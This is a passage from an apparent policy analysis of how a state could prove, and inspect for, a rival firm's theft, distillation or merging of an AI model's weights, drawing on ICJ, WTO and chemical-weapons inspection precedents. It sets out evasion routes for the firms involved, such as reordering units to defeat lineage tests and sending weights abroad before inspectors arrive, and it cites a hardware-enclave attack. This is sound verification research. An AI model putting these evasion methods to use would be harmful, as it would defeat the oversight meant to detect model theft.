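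State A would also hesitate to give the technical body M1's weights for comparison. One article requires the body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. Another bars governments from accessing models they did not train unless the owner agrees. The treaty would have to make clear that the second rule prevails. Otherwise, by submitting the weights, State A might give M1 to the government it suspects of helping to steal it.

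### Other proposals for an AI agency

In 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested that the most advanced AI efforts might eventually need something like the nuclear agency, with the power to inspect systems and test them against safety standards. Such an agency might examine M2 closely and find it safe without asking how the firm had made it. OpenAI would also have been subject to the agency, though its leaders wanted less capable models exempted.

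Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization in the same year. It would certify whether each state regulates its AI firms properly, much as the civil aviation agency audits governments rather than individual airlines. Members would refuse to import goods that contain AI from uncertified states, or to sell those states specialised AI hardware. If State A complained about M2, the organization would examine State B's laws and enforcement. It could do this without a lineage test, but State A might learn that State B's regulation was adequate and still not know whether the firm had copied M1.

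Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, also writing in 2023, went further and proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. If State B's firm released a model as capable as M1, the firm would be in breach whether it had stolen the model, distilled it or built it from scratch. Whether the model was derived from M1 would matter mainly for finding the leak. Disputes involving states with advanced AI industries would become the simplest to decide, but those states would also give up the most, because they would first have to give up those industries.

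## Burden and standard of proof

If State A finds a court or council that can hear its complaint, it must still prove its case. The burden of proof determines which side loses if a fact remains in doubt, and the standard of proof determines how sure the judges must be before they accept a fact. A party must generally prove the facts it relies on, a rule the International Court of Justice repeated in *Ahmadou Sadio Diallo* (2010).

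State A's case normally depends on three facts: that the firm made M2 from M1 (derivation), that it obtained M1's weights or answers unlawfully (unlawful access), and that State B took part or breached a duty of its own (state involvement). Proving one does not necessarily prove the others. A licensed customer can build a derivative without any unlawful access, and a firm can collect answers through false accounts without ever training on them. All three facts together are also less likely than any one alone. If derivation is 92 percent likely, unlawful access is 90 percent likely given derivation, and state involvement is 30 percent likely given both, the chance that all three are true is about 25 percent (0.92 × 0.90 × 0.30).

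State A would still bear the burden of proof if it acted first and State B sued. The United States destroyed Iranian oil platforms in 1987 and 1988, after a missile hit an American-flagged tanker and a mine damaged an American warship. Iran sued, but in Oil Platforms the ICJ (2003) required the United States to prove that Iran had carried out the attacks on the ships, because the United States was relying on self-defence. If State A banned M2 and defended the ban as a response to fraud, it would likewise have to prove the fraud.

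### Evidence in the other state's territory

Most of the evidence about M2 is in State B. Britain had the same problem in the ICJ's *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949). Two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in October 1946, and Britain tried to prove that Albania had arranged for Yugoslavia to lay them. A naval officer testified that he had seen mines loaded onto two Yugoslav minesweepers, but the Court did not find this decisive. It said that such a grave charge needed "a degree of certainty" that Britain had not reached.

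Britain also argued that Albania must at least have known about the mines. The Court held that a state's control of its territory neither proves such knowledge nor shifts the burden of proof. But that control often prevents the injured state from getting direct proof, so the Court allowed "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". The inferences still had to leave "no room for reasonable doubt".

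Britain's circumstantial evidence was strong. Albania had kept a close watch on the channel, and the Court's experts estimated that the minelayers had spent at least two hours there, passing about 500 metres from the shore. The experts ran a blacked-out boat past an Albanian lookout on a moonless night, and observers saw and heard it clearly. Albania had not protested against the minelaying or investigated it. The Court concluded that Albania must have known about the minelaying. An editorial comment on the judgment, *Corfu Channel Case*, argued that the freer use of inference had "the practical effect of shifting the burden of proof".

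State A would have trouble finding an equivalent of that night test. A large data centre is easy to see, but an observer cannot tell what text its chips are processing. Regulation may provide better evidence of what State B knew. China's 2023 rules on generative AI services, for example, allow regulators to ask a provider where its training data came from. If State B had such a rule and its regulator had reviewed M2 before release, a court could more easily infer that officials knew about the distillation. State B also could not simply plead ignorance, because in the ICJ's view a state may have to explain, up to a point, what it has done to find out.

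The Diallo case concerned negative facts, which are hard to prove. Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, expelled the Guinean businessman Ahmadou Diallo in 1996, and Guinea complained that the authorities had denied him procedural rights. The ICJ said that a claimant generally need not prove that an authority failed to follow a procedure, because an authority that followed it can usually produce documents showing this. The Court added that some duties do not normally generate documents, and that a court must take into account the time that has passed since the events.

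Guinea still needed evidence. The Court accepted that Diallo had spent 66 days in continuous detention, because Congo had no record of the release it claimed had interrupted them. But it rejected Guinea's claims of a rearrest on 14 January and of death threats because Guinea had nothing to support them. In its 2012 judgment on compensation, the Court again applied the burden flexibly because Congo might be better placed to establish some of the facts.

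The Diallo approach would help State A most if it accused State B of ignoring a complaint, because a ministry that had investigated the firm should have letters, interview notes and a decision. It would help less with proving derivation, because the relevant records belong to the firm, which may never have been required to keep them.

### How sure the judges must be

The International Court of Justice has no single standard of proof. In the Bosnia case (2007), it required "fully conclusive" evidence both to prove charges of exceptional gravity and to attribute the acts to Serbia. This standard was close to that of a criminal trial, although the ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007) notes that a state's responsibility for genocide is not criminal. For Serbia's alleged failure to prevent and punish the genocide, the Court required a high level of certainty appropriate to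 the seriousness of the charge.

Copying an AI model is far less grave than genocide, so State A could argue for a lower standard of proof. State B would reply that breaking into a company's servers is still a serious charge to bring against its intelligence service. State A might face a lower standard if it alleged only that State B had failed to investigate.

In Oil Platforms, the ICJ found the evidence insufficient to prove that Iran had laid the mine that struck a US warship. Searchers had found other mines nearby with serial numbers matching Iranian mines, including some from an Iranian ship that US forces had boarded. The Court called this "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". Iran and Iraq had both been laying mines, so evidence that Iran had laid others did not prove that it had laid this one. Similarly, a lineage test could trace a disputed model to a controlled model without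 identifying who took the controlled model's weights.

The Court was also wary of repeated accusations. Shipping publications had blamed Iran for the missile attack, but the Court did not know what their reports were based on. It repeated its earlier warning that many reports may come from a single source and, if so, carry no more weight as evidence than that source. The White House, three US agencies and several companies have accused Chinese developers of distillation. A court would want to know how many of those accusations rely on the same logs.

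In *Separate Opinion of Judge Higgins* (2003), Rosalyn Higgins complained that the Court had found the American evidence insufficient without saying what would have been enough. She thought the mining evidence was "on any test rather weighty". The only general agreement she could find was that graver charges require more confidence in the evidence. Bills, in a thesis at Lund University, concludes that the Court adapts its standard to the context, influenced mainly by sensitivity to the interests of the states before it.

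In World Trade Organization disputes, a party must first make a prima facie case, which means presenting enough evidence to raise a presumption that its claim is true. The other party then loses unless it rebuts the presumption, as the Appellate Body explained in US – Wool Shirts and Blouses (1997). *Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof* (2022) identifies a similar standard in some International Court of Justice cases. If account records and a lineage test raised a presumption against M2, State B could answer with the firm's training records. If the evidence then seemed evenly balanced, State A would lose.

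The "reasonable cause to believe" needed for the US Entity List is the least demanding test of these.

### What logs, outputs and weights can show

Access logs are most useful for proving unlawful access. Anthropic said that accounts it traced to DeepSeek sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods, and that the timing of MiniMax's campaign matched the firm's public product plans. Such details can connect many accounts to one customer, though less firmly if the customer used a reseller. Logs don't record what happens to an answer after it leaves the controlled model's servers, so they cannot show that anybody trained the alleged derivative on it.

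State B would ask for independent confirmation of the developer's logs. Anthropic said some fraudulent accounts reached Claude through other companies' cloud platforms. Those companies' records could be a second source if they were made separately from the developer's logs and someone outside the dispute could examine them.

Similarity between two models' outputs is relevant to whether one derives from the other, and State A can test for it without M2's weights if M2 is on sale. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) tested over 600 models by giving pairs of them the same prompts and checking whether their outputs agreed more often than those of unrelated models. Of the models the method identified as derivatives, 5 to 10 percent were not, and it missed 10 to 20 percent of the true derivatives. The largest model tested had 4 billion parameters,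 while M1 has a trillion, and the study mainly covered fine-tuning and similar changes, so its error rates may not apply to a large distilled model.

M1's developer can make distillation easier to detect by watermarking M1's answers, which means slightly biasing its choice of words in a secret pattern. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues found in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) that a student model picks up traces of the pattern. They could detect training on watermarked answers with a false-alarm probability below 1 in 100,000 even when those answers made up only 5 percent of the training text. The method does not work on answers collected before the developer introduced the watermark. It also cannot distinguish a firm that collected the answers itself from one that found them on the web, unless the developer used a different pattern for each group of accounts.

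Weight comparison is the strongest evidence for stolen or merged weights. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, developed a test that shuffles M1's internal units many times, which leaves its answers unchanged, and measures how closely each shuffled copy matches M2. If a firm trained M2 independently, M1's real order should match M2 no better than a random order does. With n shuffled copies, k of which match M2 at least as well as the real M1, the probability of so good a match between independent models is

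p = (k + 1) / (n + 1).

If none of 99 shuffled copies matches as closely, the p-value is 1 percent. The researchers applied their tests to 210 pairs of open models and correctly identified every pair that was not independent. Because a firm might reorder M2's units to defeat the basic test, they developed a second test that first works out which units correspond. The second test also handles some changes of architecture, but its p-values are not mathematically exact.

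Even a perfect test of this kind would show only that M1 and M2 share a history. In the merge example, the common ancestor M0 would produce a match even if the firm had never used the leaked copy of M1, so the examiner would have to look for features that M1's developer added after M0. The test would also fail to detect distillation.

| Evidence | Derivation | Unlawful access | State involvement |
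|---|---|---|---|
| Access logs | Show that someone collected answers, not what they did with them | Strong if they identify the customer behind false accounts | Only if accounts lead to a state body |
| Output similarity | Suggestive, stronger with a watermark | Little | None |
| Weight comparison | Strong for copied weights, none for distillation | Strong if M1's weights were never lawfully available | None |
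| Training records | Strongest, if complete and genuine | May show how the firm got the data | May contain official instructions |

None of these methods easily measures how much M2 gained from M1. Just Security accepts that the benefit of a particular distillation campaign is hard to measure from outside. State A could therefore prove that the firm trained M2 on M1's answers but still be unable to show whether M2 would have been much worse without them.

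### The Pangu–Qwen dispute

A 2025 dispute between two Chinese companies shows how a lineage test can fail to settle an accusation. On 30 June, Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion parameters. On 4 July, an account called HonestAGI published a paper on GitHub claiming an "extraordinary correlation" between Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation the next day, saying it had not built Pangu by further training another company's model, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025).

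HonestAGI's paper compared the spread of attention parameters, the weights that determine how a model relates words to each other, in each layer of the two models. It found a correlation of 0.927, according to zhangxinyue (2025). This comparison is much less detailed than one between the weights themselves. The figure also means little without data on how often models with separate origins score as high, because similar architectures and training methods might produce similar patterns.

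The author also pointed to a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's published code. Huawei said it had used other open-source code in line with the relevant standards, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. The notice supports the claim that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, which is different from reusing Alibaba's model weights.

Neither side was neutral. Huawei had promoted Pangu as proof that its own Ascend chips could train a large model. The anonymous accuser claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica and later deleted the analysis, although The Decoder found that an archived copy remained. The South China Morning Post disclosed in *Huawei defends AI models as home-grown after whistle-blowers raise red flags* that Alibaba owns it.

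No court or neutral examiner appears to have ruled on the claim that Huawei derived its Pangu model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Both models' weights were public, so other researchers could run better tests, and Huawei could have supported its denial with copies of Pangu saved early in training. Even proof of derivation would not have shown unlawful access, because Alibaba had released Qwen2.5-14B under a licence that lets anyone modify it, provided they keep the required notices.

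### From a test result to a probability

A lineage test measures how surprising a match would be if two models were unrelated. The judges need to know something else, namely how likely it is that M2 derives from M1 now that the test has found a match. The two are linked by Bayes' theorem:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if M2 is a derivative, divided by its probability if M2 is not. Suppose the ratio is 100. If the other evidence gave a 10 percent chance of derivation, the result raises the odds from 1:9 to 100:9, which is a probability of about 92 percent. If the other evidence gave only a 1 percent chance, the odds rise from 1:99 to 100:99, which is about 50 percent.

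A test that detects nearly every derivative and falsely matches 1 percent of other models gives a likelihood ratio of about 100. Weight comparison can have a much lower false-match rate, but the examiner must also consider mistakes and fraud. With a 1 percent chance that someone gave the examiner a copy of M1 labelled as M2, even an exact match is only about 100 times more likely if M2 is derived from M1 than if it is not.

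The starting probability should depend on evidence such as whether the firm had access to M1 and whether M2 improved faster than the firm's resources would explain. It should also reflect how State A came to suspect M2. If State A ran the same test on 100 unrelated models, it should expect about one false match, so a match found this way is weak evidence on its own. Shared descent from M0 also weakens a match as evidence of merging. If a match is 90 percent likely when the firm merged M1 into M2, but 45 percent likely when both models merely descend from M0, the likelihood ratio is only 2, and the match raises a starting probability of 10 percent to only 18 percent.

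International courts do not express standards of proof as percentages, so the last two columns of this table are only estimates of how a court or committee might react.

| Standard | What it requires | 92 percent | 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnia | "Fully conclusive" evidence of exceptionally grave charges | Probably fails | Fails |
| Corfu Channel | Inferences that leave "no room for reasonable doubt" | Probably fails | Fails |
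| Oil Platforms | "Sufficient" evidence, at a level the Court did not state | Uncertain | Probably fails |
| Balance of probabilities, common in civil courts | More likely than not | Passes | Roughly a tie, which State A loses |
| WTO prima facie case | Enough to raise a presumption | Probably passes, unless State B rebuts it | Uncertain |
| Entity List | "Reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts | Passes | Probably passes |

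To reach a 99 percent probability of derivation, State A would need a likelihood ratio of 891 if it started from 10 percent, and 9,801 if it started from 1 percent. It could reach that ratio by combining evidence. For example, logs that were 10 times more likely if the model was a derivative than if it was not would raise a 50 percent probability to about 91 percent. But State A can multiply the likelihood ratios for the logs and the test only if the two do not share a possible source of error.

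### When a state refuses to produce the weights

A firm that won't let anyone examine the disputed model's weights may be hiding a theft or just protecting a valuable file. Judges can draw an adverse inference, which means treating the refusal as a sign that the evidence would have hurt the party withholding it.

The WTO's main precedent is Canada – Aircraft (1999), in which Brazil accused Canada of subsidising exports of regional jets. The panel asked Canada for the financing terms of one sale. Canada refused, arguing among other things that the panel's procedures did not protect business secrets well enough. The Appellate Body held that governments have a duty to answer such requests and that a panel may draw an adverse inference if they don't. The panel had chosen not to draw one. The Appellate Body said it might have done so itself but let the panel's decision stand, so Brazil lost on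 that point.

The International Court of Justice was more cautious in the Bosnia case. Serbia had supplied minutes of its Supreme Defence Council with passages blacked out, and Bosnia asked the Court to demand the full text. The Court declined because Bosnia had extensive other evidence, especially from the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal. It also drew no adverse inference from the missing passages. The Court's vice-president, Awn Al-Khasawneh, argued in dissent that it should have either demanded the documents or drawn inferences more freely. Edina Becirevic, in a November 2007 article listed by Balkan Witness, wrote that newly published transcripts contained hints that the Court might have been wrong to clear Serbia of blame for the genocide.

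How much a refusal proves depends on how often innocent firms would also refuse. Suppose 90 percent of firms with a derivative would refuse to give their weights to a foreign government, and 60 percent of innocent firms would too. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so a refusal raises a 10 percent probability that the firm has a derivative to only about 14 percent. If State A instead proposed a neutral expert who would report only whether the models matched, perhaps 5 percent of innocent firms would refuse. If 90 percent of firms with a derivative still refused, the ratio would be 18, and a refusal would raise the same 10 percent to about 67 percent. State A therefore has good reason to propose a confidential examination before it asks for an adverse inference.

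Inferring state involvement would be harder. State B may lack the legal power to make the firm cooperate, in which case the firm's refusal is weak evidence that the government was involved. If State B ordered the firm not to cooperate, State A would have a better argument, although State B could still say it was protecting a national asset.

State A may also have evidence it wants to keep secret. In the Corfu Channel case, Britain refused to produce naval orders, and the Court drew no adverse inference. State A could likewise withhold M1's weights and the full logs, but it has the burden of proof and might not be able to meet it without them.

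### Shifting the burden to the accused

State A might want a treaty to go further and require State B to prove that M2 is not a derivative. Intellectual property law has precedents for this. Under Article 34 of TRIPS, which covers patents on manufacturing processes, a court must in certain cases presume that a rival made an identical product with the patented process unless the rival proves otherwise. One such case is when the patent owner has made reasonable efforts but cannot find out which process the rival used. The court must take into account the rival's interest in protecting its manufacturing secrets.

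The 2020 US-China trade deal contains a similar rule for trade secrets. In a Chinese civil case, the burden of proof shifts to the accused party if the owner shows that the accused had access to the secret and used materially the same information. China had already added a version of this rule to its unfair competition law in 2019. Beijing could therefore not easily object to the principle, but the rule covers claims against companies in domestic courts, not claims against states.

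The argument for shifting the burden is strongest when State A has evidence of both access and resemblance. If a firm accused of copying weights trained M2 from scratch, it should be able to show where training began and how the weights changed by producing a few saved versions of the model. State A may have no other way to learn what happened.

A firm accused of distillation would have a much harder task, because it would have to show that trillions of tokens contained no answers taken unlawfully from M1. The public web is full of chatbot text, a data supplier may have concealed its sources, and a smaller developer may not have kept complete records. Suppose State A accuses 100 firms, 10 of which have built derivatives, and 20 percent of the innocent ones cannot document their data. Reversing the burden would condemn 18 innocent firms, more than the 10 guilty ones. It would also let State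 A's companies use accusations to force their competitors to disclose valuable training methods.

A fairer rule would shift only the duty to produce evidence. State A would first have to present account records or a lineage test with a known error rate, along with some evidence that the firm had access to M1. State B would then have to obtain the firm's training records for a confidential examination or give a good reason why it could not. State A would still lose if the evidence remained evenly balanced.

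This rule would work better if a treaty also required developers of large models to keep a list of data sources and saved versions of the weights. Under the reasoning in Diallo, a missing document counts for more when carrying out the duty in question would normally produce one. A firm that failed to keep the required records could no longer say that their absence was innocent, although State A would still need separate evidence that State B was involved.

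## Challenge inspections of model weights

If State B refuses to produce the firm's files, State A can ask a court to draw an adverse inference, but nobody will have examined M2. A treaty could instead let State A demand an inspection in State B at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a detailed procedure of this kind, called a challenge inspection.

### The chemical weapons procedure

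Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, published by the OPCW, lets a member state demand an inspection of any facility or location in another member state, which must let the inspectors in. The accusing state sends the request to the Executive Council and the Director-General at the same time. It must name the provision it thinks the other state broke and supply the information behind its suspicion, but it can withhold the exact location until shortly before the inspectors arrive.

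The Council can stop an inspection only if a three-quarters majority, 31 of its 41 members, considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the convention's scope. The accuser and the accused cannot vote.

The convention's Verification Annex, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets the timetable.

| Step | Deadline |
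|---|---|
| Director-General acknowledges the request | 1 hour |
| Council may block the inspection | 12 hours after receiving the request |
| Inspected state learns the location | At least 12 hours before the team lands |
| Inspected state starts recording vehicles that leave the site | 12 hours after the team lands |
| Team reaches the site's perimeter | 36 hours after it lands |
| Talks over where the perimeter runs must end | 72 hours after the team reaches it |
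| Team gets inside | 108 hours after it lands |
| Inspection ends | 84 hours later, unless the inspected state agrees to more |
| Preliminary report | 72 hours after the team returns to base |
| Draft final report to the inspected state | 20 days after the inspection |
| Final report | 30 days after the inspection |

A state that receives the minimum notice and uses every permitted delay can keep inspectors out for 120 hours. Access is faster at most sites that a state has already declared to the organization, where the team must reach the perimeter within 24 hours of landing and enter after a briefing of at most three hours.

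The inspected state must then allow "the greatest degree of access", subject to its constitutional rules on property and searches. It can protect unrelated secrets through managed access, such as removing papers, covering equipment, logging off computers, or limiting sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals. It can also restrict inspectors to a certain number of buildings, which they choose at random. If it hides something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is irrelevant, perhaps by lifting part of a cover.

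The final report gives the inspectors' factual findings and describes how much access they had. The Council then decides whether the state broke the convention.

### Why no state has requested one

No party requested a challenge inspection between 1997, when the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force, and July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). None appears to have done so since.

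Cuba has accused the United States of breaking the Chemical Weapons Convention at Guantánamo Bay, and the United States has accused Iran, Russia and Syria of breaking it. In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed suspected chemical weapons sites in Syria. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) takes up a question from Paul Walker of the environmental group Green Cross International, who asked why the United States had not requested an inspection if it knew enough to choose targets.

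Sudan is a more recent example. In 2025 the United States concluded that Sudan's army had used chemical weapons the year before. Sudan's army-backed government denies this. In July 2026 the United States called for immediate and unrestricted access for inspectors and said Sudan's own inquiry was no substitute, according to The National's *US demands immediate inspections of Sudan's chemical weapons and warns of consequences* (2026). The National's *Sudan shunned by anti-chemical weapons body amid scrutiny of army attacks* (2026) reported that by late November some members had made the milder request for clarification, and that the Director-General complained that her staff had received no detailed information. Neither article mentions a formal request for a challenge inspection.

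Five European states also chose clarification when they questioned Russia through the Council on 5 March 2026. Russia replied eight days later, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026).

Governments have good reasons to prefer the milder procedure. A request for an inspection may expose intelligence sources, and the accused state can retaliate with a request of its own. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim to have been cleared, even if it moved the evidence before they arrived. The organization has also sent special missions to countries including Syria, Ukraine and Britain without using the challenge procedure. The threat of an inspection may have deterred violations, but the absence of requests cannot show this.

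The long disuse has also left gaps in preparation. At the end of May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had not named an airport or other entry point for inspectors, and 107 had supplied no information on the radio frequencies inspectors could use. The OPCW found it hard to keep specialists because inspectors could serve for only seven years, and it has begun to rehire former ones. A similar limit could do more harm to an AI inspectorate, which would have to compete with AI laboratories for staff.

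### Nuclear inspections in Romania and North Korea

The International Atomic Energy Agency can ask for a special inspection if it finds a state's information inadequate, so no rival state has to make the request. The agency needs the state's agreement to visit additional places, although its Board can declare access essential and urgent.

In 1992 Romania's new government invited the agency to look into work done under the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu. Inspectors confirmed that Romanian scientists had secretly separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985. The government wanted the truth known and had little reason to obstruct the inspectors. State B might likewise welcome inspectors if it suspected that the firm had lied to it about M2.

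North Korea, by contrast, refused a special inspection in 1993. The agency's samples suggested that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared, and American satellite images pointed to two undeclared waste sites. When the agency requested the inspection in February, North Korea said the sites were military, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Board reported it to the UN Security Council in April, but the agency does not appear to have ever inspected the two sites.

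The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty would make inspections harder to start than the chemical convention does. Within 96 hours of a request, at least 30 of the 51 members of its executive council would have to vote for the inspection. The team would arrive within six days and could stay for up to 130 days with an extension. The treaty has not entered into force, so no state has been able to use this procedure.

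The slower pace suits inspections for underground nuclear explosions because the evidence lasts. An explosion leaves a cavity and produces radioactive argon-37, half of which remains after 35 days. An AI firm can delete a file in much less time and leave no comparable physical trace.

### What inspectors would need from M2's developer

A chemical weapons inspection targets a particular site, but the firm may keep M2 in several places, such as the data centre that serves customers, the cluster that trained it and a backup store abroad. State A should therefore name the model in its request, and the treaty should require the firm to produce the files from wherever it keeps them. If the firm rents servers in a third country, that country would also have to join the treaty and admit inspectors.

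The files depend on the accusation:

| Accusation | Files to examine | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | M2's final weights and earliest saved versions | Compare them with M1 |
| Distillation | M2's training text and list of sources | Search for answers in M1's logs |
| Merge with a leaked copy | M2 and the firm's own model before the merge | Compare how M1 and M2 each changed M0 |

In the merge case, the examiner can subtract the common ancestor. If w₀ stands for M0's weights and w′ for the firm's own version of M0, then averaging M1 into that version gives

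w₂ − w₀ = λ(w₁ − w₀) + (1 − λ)(w′ − w₀).

If the firm's own changes to M0 are unrelated to those that M1's developer made, the examiner can estimate M1's share of the merge as

λ ≈ (w₂ − w₀)·(w₁ − w₀) / |w₁ − w₀|².

The dot means multiplying the two sets of changes position by position and adding the results. If a firm never used M1, its model should score near zero. But two developers who train M0 on similar text may change it in similar ways, so the examiner should also score other models developed from M0 without M1.

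To check for distillation, the examiner has to compare M1's logs with M2's training text, but neither company will want to show its file to the other. A cryptographic technique called private set intersection lets them count the passages that appear in both files without revealing the rest. Some web browsers use a form of it to check passwords against lists of stolen ones. The technique would find copied answers but not ones that M2's developer had paraphrased or translated, as the Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers did with o1's.

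The Chemical Weapons Convention bars nationals of both the accusing and the inspected state from the inspection team. In a dispute between the United States and China, that rule would exclude many people experienced with very large models. The treaty organization would need a few permanent specialists from other countries. It should also publish the test code before any dispute arises, so that neither side can tailor it to a particular model.

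Managed access would need adapting too. Logging off the firm's computers would end the inspection, because the evidence is on them. The limit on chemical samples is a better precedent. Under a similar limit, the inspectors would learn only whether M2 matches M1. If the test compares M2 with M1 and with 999 shuffled copies of M1, it can report the number of shuffled copies that match at least as well as M1 does. That number has 1,000 possible values, so it reveals about 10 bits of information, compared with the 16 trillion bits in M2's weights. The treaty should still limit the number of tests, since State A could learn about M2's design by submitting a series of slightly different models.

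### Three ways to compare two secret models

The simplest method is to let inspectors handle the weights. They bring M1 to the firm's premises, load both models onto a computer with no network connection, and run the test. This needs no new technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access can often substitute for technical methods that are not yet feasible. But State A would have to send M1 to the country it suspects of stealing it. State A is more likely to agree if M1 has already leaked or become obsolete.

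Alternatively, the two states could use a sealed facility in a neutral country. Each would deliver its model on an encrypted drive to a machine that both had inspected. The machine would run only the agreed test and print the result, and officials from both sides would then destroy its storage. The facility could be small, because the machine can compare the models one layer at a time. At 5 gigabytes per second, the machine would read both files in about 13 minutes.

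The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a similar problem between 1996 and 2002, when they developed instruments to examine material from nuclear weapons. The instruments took classified measurements but displayed only a red or green light. The three built prototypes but never used them under an agreement.

No one appears to have built a sealed facility for comparing rival states' models. According to Baker and colleagues, small computing clusters that two states can jointly secure still need to be built. Scher and Thiergart also discuss trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a chip that run only approved code and hide the data from the machine's owner. They expected basic versions soon, but doubted that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

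Later work supports that doubt. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. With equipment costing less than $1,000, they extracted secrets from the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors and could undermine Nvidia's equivalent. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which the state hosting it would have. A neutral facility would therefore need guards from both sides as well as secure chips.

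A third method would let both models stay where they are. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they ran a calculation correctly on a secret file without revealing the file. The firm could use one to prove the result of a lineage test, but whoever makes the proof normally has to know all the secret inputs, and neither side has both M1 and M2. Other cryptographic methods let two parties calculate jointly on separate secrets, but they require much more computation.

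The cryptographic method may work best for the leaked copy. If M1 is already public, the firm has both files and can make the proof alone, provided State A confirms that the public copy is genuine.

In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang reported proving a single run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. M1 has about 77 times as many parameters, and their proof covered one model's output rather than a comparison of two models' weights. No published demonstration appears to have compared two secret models of M1's size.

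| Method | Main risk | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors handle the weights | An inspector or the host copies a model | Usable now if both sides accept the risk |
| Sealed neutral facility | Someone has tampered with the machine | Parts exist, but apparently no facility that rival states trust |
| Cryptographic proof | Cost, and neither side has both models | Apparently not yet shown at this scale |

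None of these methods works if the examiner receives the wrong file. The inspected party might present a model other than M2, or State A might supply one other than M1. Scher and Thiergart consider confirming a model's identity one of the main difficulties in evaluating another country's AI. They suggest checking that the examined code and weights match those used in training or deployment. For M2, the examiner could put the same random set of questions to the file and the public service and compare the answers.

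### Files move faster than inspectors

Over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, sending the 2 terabytes of M2 takes

(2 × 10¹² × 8) / 10¹⁰ = 1,600 seconds,

or about 27 minutes. The firm could send 27 copies abroad during the 12 hours' notice that the chemical convention guarantees, and 270 in the five days before inspectors had to be let in. It could then delete the original in less time than one copy takes.

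The convention's rules for securing a site would not stop this. Inspectors may record and search departing vehicles, but they may not search people who leave on foot or in their own cars. A drive that holds M2 fits in a pocket, and the firm can also send the file over its network. Evidence is harder to remove from a chemical plant, where inspectors can take soil, air and wipe samples and might find a chemical's breakdown products after workers have removed the chemical itself.

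Inspectors could limit the data centre's network connection instead. Scher and Thiergart propose limiting the data that flows in and out of groups of chips, so that the chips cannot take part in a large distributed training run but can still answer text requests. If a similar limit let M2's data centre send out only 10 megabits per second, the file would take about 18 and a half days to leave, whereas the entire chemical procedure, from minimum notice to the end of the inspection, takes at most eight and a half days. The centre could still send its customers roughly 300,000 tokens per second, at about 4 bytes per token.

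The limit would have to apply as soon as State B received notice, so someone would have to install a trusted device beforehand. It would not prevent the firm from deleting M2.

### Hash commitments and training records

A treaty could make deletion less useful by requiring developers to register their files in advance. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, commonly 256 bits long. Changing a single weight produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same fingerprint.

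When the firm released M2, it would send the organization fingerprints of M2's weights, saved versions, training code and list of data sources. The organization could not reconstruct the files from these fingerprints. At an inspection, the firm would have to produce files that matched them. Deleting the files would breach the firm's duty to keep them.

Fingerprinting M2 would take about 17 minutes at 2 gigabytes per second. The firm could also divide the file into 2 million pieces of 1 megabyte and repeatedly combine their fingerprints in pairs until one remained. It could later prove that a piece belonged to the registered file by supplying that piece and about 21 other fingerprints, totaling less than a kilobyte. An inspector could therefore check a few randomly chosen layers without seeing the rest of M2.

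A fingerprint establishes what each model contained on a certain date. It cannot show that M2 descends from M1, because even light fine-tuning changes the fingerprint completely. The date also protects the firm, because a weight comparison can show that two models are related but usually not which came first. If the firm had published M2, State A could fine-tune it, call the result M1 and accuse the firm of theft. State A should therefore have to show that it registered M1 before M2 came out.

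With training records, an examiner can also take two consecutive saved versions of M2, rerun the training between them on the declared data, and check that the result matches the second version apart from small rounding differences. If M2 took 10²⁶ operations to train and the firm had saved 10,000 evenly spaced versions, rerunning one interval would take 10²² operations. By the MIRI draft's estimate, 16 H100 chips would need a week for that many operations, so 256 would need about 10 hours.

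The examiner can choose the intervals at random. If the firm falsified a fraction f of them, the chance that n checks find at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

With 20 checks, the examiner has an 88 percent chance of catching a firm that falsified 10 percent of the intervals, but only an 18 percent chance if it falsified 1 percent. Developers can do a lot of distillation in a short stage at the end of training, so the examiner should check that stage separately.

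These checks cover only what the firm has declared. Baker and colleagues treat the search for undeclared computing as a separate task, and their methods are meant for projects that use thousands of chips for months. Fine-tuning or merging a stolen model can take much less computing. Interviews and whistleblower programmes may be more useful for detecting such work. Baker and colleagues consider both relatively simple, but say it is unclear how effective they are. Interviews fail if people can lie undetected, and whistleblowing depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are.

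### Article X of the MIRI draft

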